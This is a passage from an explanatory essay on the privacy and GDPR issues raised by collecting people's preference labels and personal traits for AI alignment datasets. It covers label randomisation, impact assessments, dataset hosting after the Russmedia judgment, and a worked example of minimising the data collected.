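The instructions told annotators to rely solely on their own opinion and suggested religion and politics as topics for the prompts they wrote. A developer that gives such instructions can hardly argue that the labels reflect its rulebook rather than the annotators' opinions. The prompts that Meta wrote in advance were safer, because the company had excluded politics, health and human rights. Annotators also had to leave out identifying details, since the stated goal was anonymous data. But leaving out names and addresses doesn't make the dataset anonymous, because it keeps each person's choices together, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons.

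*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise that gave the public a say in how a model should behave, rather than leaving the decision to developers alone. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which ran the exercise with Anthropic, asked a representative group of about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on each other's proposals. The organisers turned the results into a written constitution, which an AI model then used to judge answers during training. The individual votes could reveal political opinions, but they do not appear in the constitution. A European organiser would need an Article 9 exception to collect the votes, and could delete them once the constitution was finished.

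For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including the Netherlands, to rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain their choices. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI also recorded participants' age, gender, race, education and use of AI, and released a dataset. Race is on the Article 9 list. The announcement mentions no consent form, ethics review or licence.

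OpenAI later invited the participants back. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 685 returned and that each saw only conversations they had rated the first time. So someone must have kept a record linking participants to their earlier answers. OpenAI seems likely to repeat such exercises, since its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment as a form of public feedback the company is investing in.

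| Project | People | Countries | Traits recorded | Answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 38 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, core beliefs | Median of 19 comparisons |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation | Median of 67 comparisons |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 | 1 | Age, gender, income, region | About 34 votes on average |
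| OpenAI's public input | About 1,000 | 19 | Age, gender, race, education, use of AI | 5 to 20 ranked prompts |

### Pluralism against privacy

These projects had good reasons to record so much. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% another, a dataset that keeps only the winner teaches the model that everyone agrees. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, want developers to publish each annotator's labels and collect information about annotators' backgrounds. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Background information also lets a developer see which groups are missing from its panel and give more weight to those that are underrepresented.

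Training a model to represent disagreement therefore seems to require labels linked to people and their backgrounds, and that link makes their beliefs deducible. Better datasets make this conflict worse. Zhang and colleagues found that current models tend to offer answers with very similar values. In their example, a grieving user might prefer words of faith or secular comfort, but annotators cannot show which they prefer if every answer is secular. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of answer sets with at least one traditional option rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on such sets learned people's values much better. But an annotator's choice between a prayer and a breathing exercise reveals more about their religion than a choice between two breathing exercises.

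In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) went further, asking 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and state which parts of their identity had shaped each judgment. The answers were richer than a list of demographic traits, since a person's religion might matter for one text and their disability for another. Participants also disclosed in writing what someone would otherwise have to infer from their labels. Some found the emotional exposure difficult.

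But representing disagreement often takes less personal data than these projects collected. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained models on different versions of them. Keeping every rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than using the majority vote. The researchers needed the separate ratings for that comparison, but they didn't need to know who gave them. A file that records "three people called this toxic and two did not" preserves the disagreement without an annotator identifier.

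The same study also compared groups, which does require background data. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White and female participants scored between 3.4 and 5.0 percentage points better on the measures tested than models trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. But members of the same group often disagreed about toxicity, with agreement within each group of only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Someone's politics was therefore a rough guide to their ratings, and a developer that records it should be able to explain what the extra data adds.

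Only a model that learns the preferences of particular individuals needs long response histories linked to one participant code. A developer should therefore decide what kind of disagreement to represent before deciding what to store.

### What each safeguard protects and costs

Written guidelines keep most personal beliefs out of the labels. They suit questions on which the developer already has a position, such as whether an answer gives the correct dose of a medicine, but developers can't use them to find out what the public thinks about assisted dying. Developers that use them for contested questions also replace the annotators' values with their own, which the four projects wanted to avoid.

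Dropping the annotator identifier unlinks each person's labels, which removes most of what fifty labels would reveal together. But the developer can then no longer spot a careless annotator, limit the influence of a prolific one or delete one person's labels on request. Meta removed more than 350 annotators who failed quality checks, which required some way to connect each annotator's work.

A developer can keep part of that benefit by giving each person a new code at intervals, for example after every ten labels. In the earlier 60/40 illustration, confidence about which group an average member belongs to would fall from 98% with fifty linked labels to about 69% with ten. The developer can run its quality checks within each batch, and annotators can keep their own codes in case they want to withdraw. Rotating codes fails if other data link the batches again, such as an exact time stamp or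 an unusual combination of age, country and religion. It also does little while the developer keeps a list of which codes belong together.

Using broader categories for traits mainly makes people harder to identify. PRISM sorted its 137 descriptions of religion into a few groups, such as Christian, Muslim and no affiliation, for some of its analysis. Publishing only the groups would have made participants with rare faiths less conspicuous, but "Muslim" is legally as much a religious belief as a more exact answer. Removing the sensitive trait requires leaving the question out or replacing it with one about something Article 9 does not list. In Italy, Meta recorded whether annotators were Italian or foreign nationals as a stand-in for ethnicity. Nationality is not on the list, although it can hint at ethnic origin. This substitute describes the panel less precisely, since "foreign national"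 groups a Swiss banker with a Nigerian nurse.

Written reasons should be stored separately, because they can both state a belief and identify the person who holds it. Meta used them partly to check that annotators were paying attention. A developer with the same aim could let only the auditors open the file and delete it after the audit. If the developer wants to train on the reasons, it could first rewrite them as general criteria, such as "mention palliative care", and store those without a participant code. This would lose the original wording and the link to a particular person's choices, which can matter when a reason makes sense only in light of that person's experience.

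Group totals replace individual labels with counts. Hitzig and colleagues offer some evidence on what aggregation loses. They published all the criteria that participants wrote or rated, an average of 15.4 per prompt, and a condensed version with about four. Both versions predicted people's choices between new answers a little over 60% of the time. The full version matched the crowd's overall order for 75% of pairs and the condensed version for 76%, so condensing the criteria barely affected the prediction of average preferences. However, the condensed version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives. A count of how many people chose each answer keeps more of the disagreement than a list of the most popular criteria.

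Totals can still reveal individual answers. If a table reports that all four Jewish participants in Portugal preferred answer A, anyone who knows one of them can tell how that person answered. A minimum group size helps with small groups, but larger groups can also be unanimous, so a developer should also merge or withhold cells where nearly everyone agreed.

Developers can also limit the sensitive data they collect through their choice of questions. In Anthropic's *Public Record* survey, most questions about AI did not divide Americans strongly by party. Answers to such questions reveal little about a person's politics, even when that person has answered many of them. A developer that wants to know how cautious a chatbot should be can often ask about caution directly, without asking about abortion.

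Restricted access reduces the number of people who can misuse a dataset. Researchers might analyse it on a secure server and take away only results that staff have checked. This protects annotators better than terms attached to a download, but it costs money and makes the work harder for outsiders to reproduce. The developer still needs its own Article 9 exception.

### Flipping some labels at random

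Randomising labels protects annotators by making each recorded choice deniable. Before a label leaves the annotator's browser, software keeps it with a set probability and otherwise replaces it with the opposite choice. Survey researchers have used versions of this technique, called randomised response, since the 1960s to ask about drug use and other things people prefer to hide.

The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon, written ε. For a choice between two answers, the software keeps the true label with probability

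p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With ε = 1, p is about 0.73, so roughly one label in four is false. Any reported label is at most e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely under one true choice as under the other. A smaller ε gives more protection, and at ε = 0 the labels are completely random.

The noise brings groups closer together. If 60% of a group agree with a statement, the share of recorded agreements becomes

0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 ≈ 0.55

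In a group where 40% agree, the recorded rate becomes about 45%. Each recorded "agree" now multiplies the odds that someone belongs to the first group by about 1.2, compared with 1.5 for a true "agree". An average member of that group would have 27.3 recorded agreements in fifty labels, 4.6 more than the number of disagreements. The odds are then 1.2⁴·⁶, or about 2.4 to 1, so the labeling history gives about 70% confidence that the person belongs to the first group, instead of 98%.

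The developer can still estimate what the whole panel thinks, because it knows how often the software flips a label and can correct for that. But the correction magnifies random error. For the same precision on a question that divides people fairly evenly, it needs about

1 / (2p − 1)² ≈ 4.7

times as many labels. At a constant price per label, a $500,000 contract would become one for more than $2.3 million.

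The 70% also depends on the modest gap between the groups. Ten questions about abortion, for example, might each split its opponents and supporters 90% to 10%. An average member's ten randomised labels would then still identify the right group with about 95% confidence. Randomisation therefore protects people least when they answer many questions about the same strong conviction.

The formal guarantee weakens in the same way, because privacy losses add up. Fifty labels from one person with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 50 in the worst case, which guarantees practically nothing. To keep the total at 1, each label would need an ε of 0.02. The software would then keep the true choice only 50.5% of the time, and the developer would need about 10,000 times as many labels. A developer that wants a meaningful guarantee can ask each person only a few questions.

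Research on private preference learning tries to reduce the error that privacy protections add. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) compares adding noise to each label with having a trusted organisation collect the true labels and add noise to what it learns from them. The extra error shrinks much faster under the second method as the dataset grows. *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains a model in stages and uses the privately trained model from each stage to help label data for the next. At the same level of privacy, its models won up to 2.5 times as many comparisons as models trained on randomised labels.

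Approaches that rely on a trusted organisation have a legal disadvantage when that organisation is the developer, which receives the true labels and so still needs an Article 9 exception for them. If the browser randomises each choice before sending it, the developer never receives the true one. Under the reasoning in NADA Austria, a single label with ε = 1 then probably reveals too little to count as sensitive, though no court has decided this. The argument fails for a long history of one person's labels, and a written reason next to a label would undo the protection.

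### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, such as large-scale use of special category data. The GDPR does not define "large scale", but regulators consider the number of people, the amount of data, the duration and the geographical reach. Their guidelines also list nine signs of high risk, including sensitive data, vulnerable people and new technology. Under these guidelines, two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. A project that pays crowd workers in several countries for their moral views will normally need one.

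The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. For a preference dataset, the most useful part is likely to be a test of what the labels reveal. The developer could run a pilot with volunteers who consent to state their religion and politics, then try to predict both from their labels. If the predictions are little better than chance, the developer has evidence for storing the labels with lighter protection. If the predictions are accurate, the developer can shorten the histories or change the questions while changes are still easy to make.

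The developer must also ask for the views of the people concerned, where appropriate. Annotators may know of risks that a legal department would miss, such as clients being able to see workers' names on a platform. If the risk remains high despite the measures, the developer must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases.

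In July 2025, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, finalised guidance on annotating training data. It wants developers to limit labels to what the model's intended function requires, write a protocol for annotators and check label quality throughout the project. For sensitive labels, it recommends objective criteria and stronger security. The guidance mostly concerns labels that describe people in the data, such as labels for faces in photographs, so it only partly fits preference labels.

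Its necessity requirement still applies well to an annotator's profile. Zhang and colleagues recorded political orientation to measure the make-up of their panel, but did not use it to balance the panel. A French developer that did the same would have to explain why it needed to record each person's politics alongside their labels, when an anonymous poll of the panel could have produced the same percentages.

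### When someone else hosts the dataset

Developers usually publish datasets on sites run by other companies. The CJEU's judgment in *Russmedia*, case C-492/23, may make such sites more careful. The case concerned an advertisement that an unknown person posted on a Romanian online marketplace in 2018. It included a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The operator removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

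On 2 December 2025, the court held that the marketplace operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, together with the person who had placed it. Before publication, such an operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser shows that this person has given explicit consent or that another Article 9 exception applies. It also needs security measures against the copying of such advertisements to other sites. The operator could not avoid these duties by relying on the EU's liability rules for hosting services.

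If the same reasoning covers dataset hosts, they would have to check for columns such as "religion", and probably for linked moral judgments, before a dataset goes online. A dataset almost never describes only the person who uploads it, so the host would have to ask for evidence of consent or another exception. The duty to prevent copying would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of a site that exists to let people download files.

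The comparison is limited because the court relied partly on the marketplace's commercial use of the advertisements and on terms that gave it broad rights to copy, change and pass on their content. A host that only stores files on a developer's instructions has a better argument that it is a processor, while one that promotes datasets, displays their rows and uses them for its own services looks more like the marketplace. Until a court decides, a developer would be wise to upload a clear explanation of the Article 9 exception it relies on with the data, and to offer sensitive files only on request.

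### A worked example

Suppose a developer in Vienna wants its chatbot to discuss the end of life more sensitively. It plans to pay 2,000 people in Austria, Poland and Portugal to compare 60 pairs of answers each. It wants to record their religion, voting intention and written reasons, then publish everything under annotator identifiers. It could work through the plan in this order:

1. **Decide what it needs to learn.** The developer wants to know how opinion divides on each question and whether the chatbot treats religious users worse. Voting intention helps with neither, so it drops that question.
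2. **Move what it can to a rulebook.** Twenty of the 60 pairs test whether an answer is accurate and easy to understand. Trained staff can judge those from guidelines, which leaves 40 pairs about moral questions.
3. **Shorten the histories.** To measure how opinion divides, the developer doesn't need to know how one person answered all 40 questions. It changes the identifier after every five labels and mixes the subjects within each batch. With the 60/40 groups from the illustration, confidence in an average member's group falls from 96% to 60%.
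4. **Consider randomising the labels.** With 2,000 answers to a question, flipping labels at ε = 1 would widen the margin of error from about 2 to 5 percentage points. For the roughly 670 people in each country it would be about 8 points, which is too rough to compare the countries. The developer decides against it.
5. **Separate the question about religion.** It first tests the chatbot with invented users of different faiths. If that shows a problem it can't explain, it invites 400 people to a second study and asks only them for their religion, in broad categories and on a separate form.
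6. **Find an exception for what remains.** A direct choice about assisted dying may reveal a philosophical belief or political opinion even in a batch of five. The developer therefore asks for explicit consent, with separate boxes for training and publication, and offers other work at the same pay to those who decline.
7. **Complete the impact assessment before collecting the first label.** A pilot with 100 volunteers shows that one pair, which quotes a papal encyclical, separates Catholics from everyone else. The developer rewrites it.
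8. **Publish less than it holds.** It releases the number of people in each country who chose each answer, and withholds any cell with fewer than 20 people or near-unanimous agreement. The individual labels stay on a restricted server until training and quality checks are finished, and then it deletes them.

The order of the steps matters because the early ones can make later ones unnecessary. A developer that starts with the consent form will probably ask for permission to collect everything in its original plan, including the voting intentions it had no use for. The same steps would lead to a different result for a chatbot that adapts to each user's values. The chatbot needs a long history for each user under one code, so the developer could not rotate the identifiers and would have to rely much more on consent, security and the right to withdraw.
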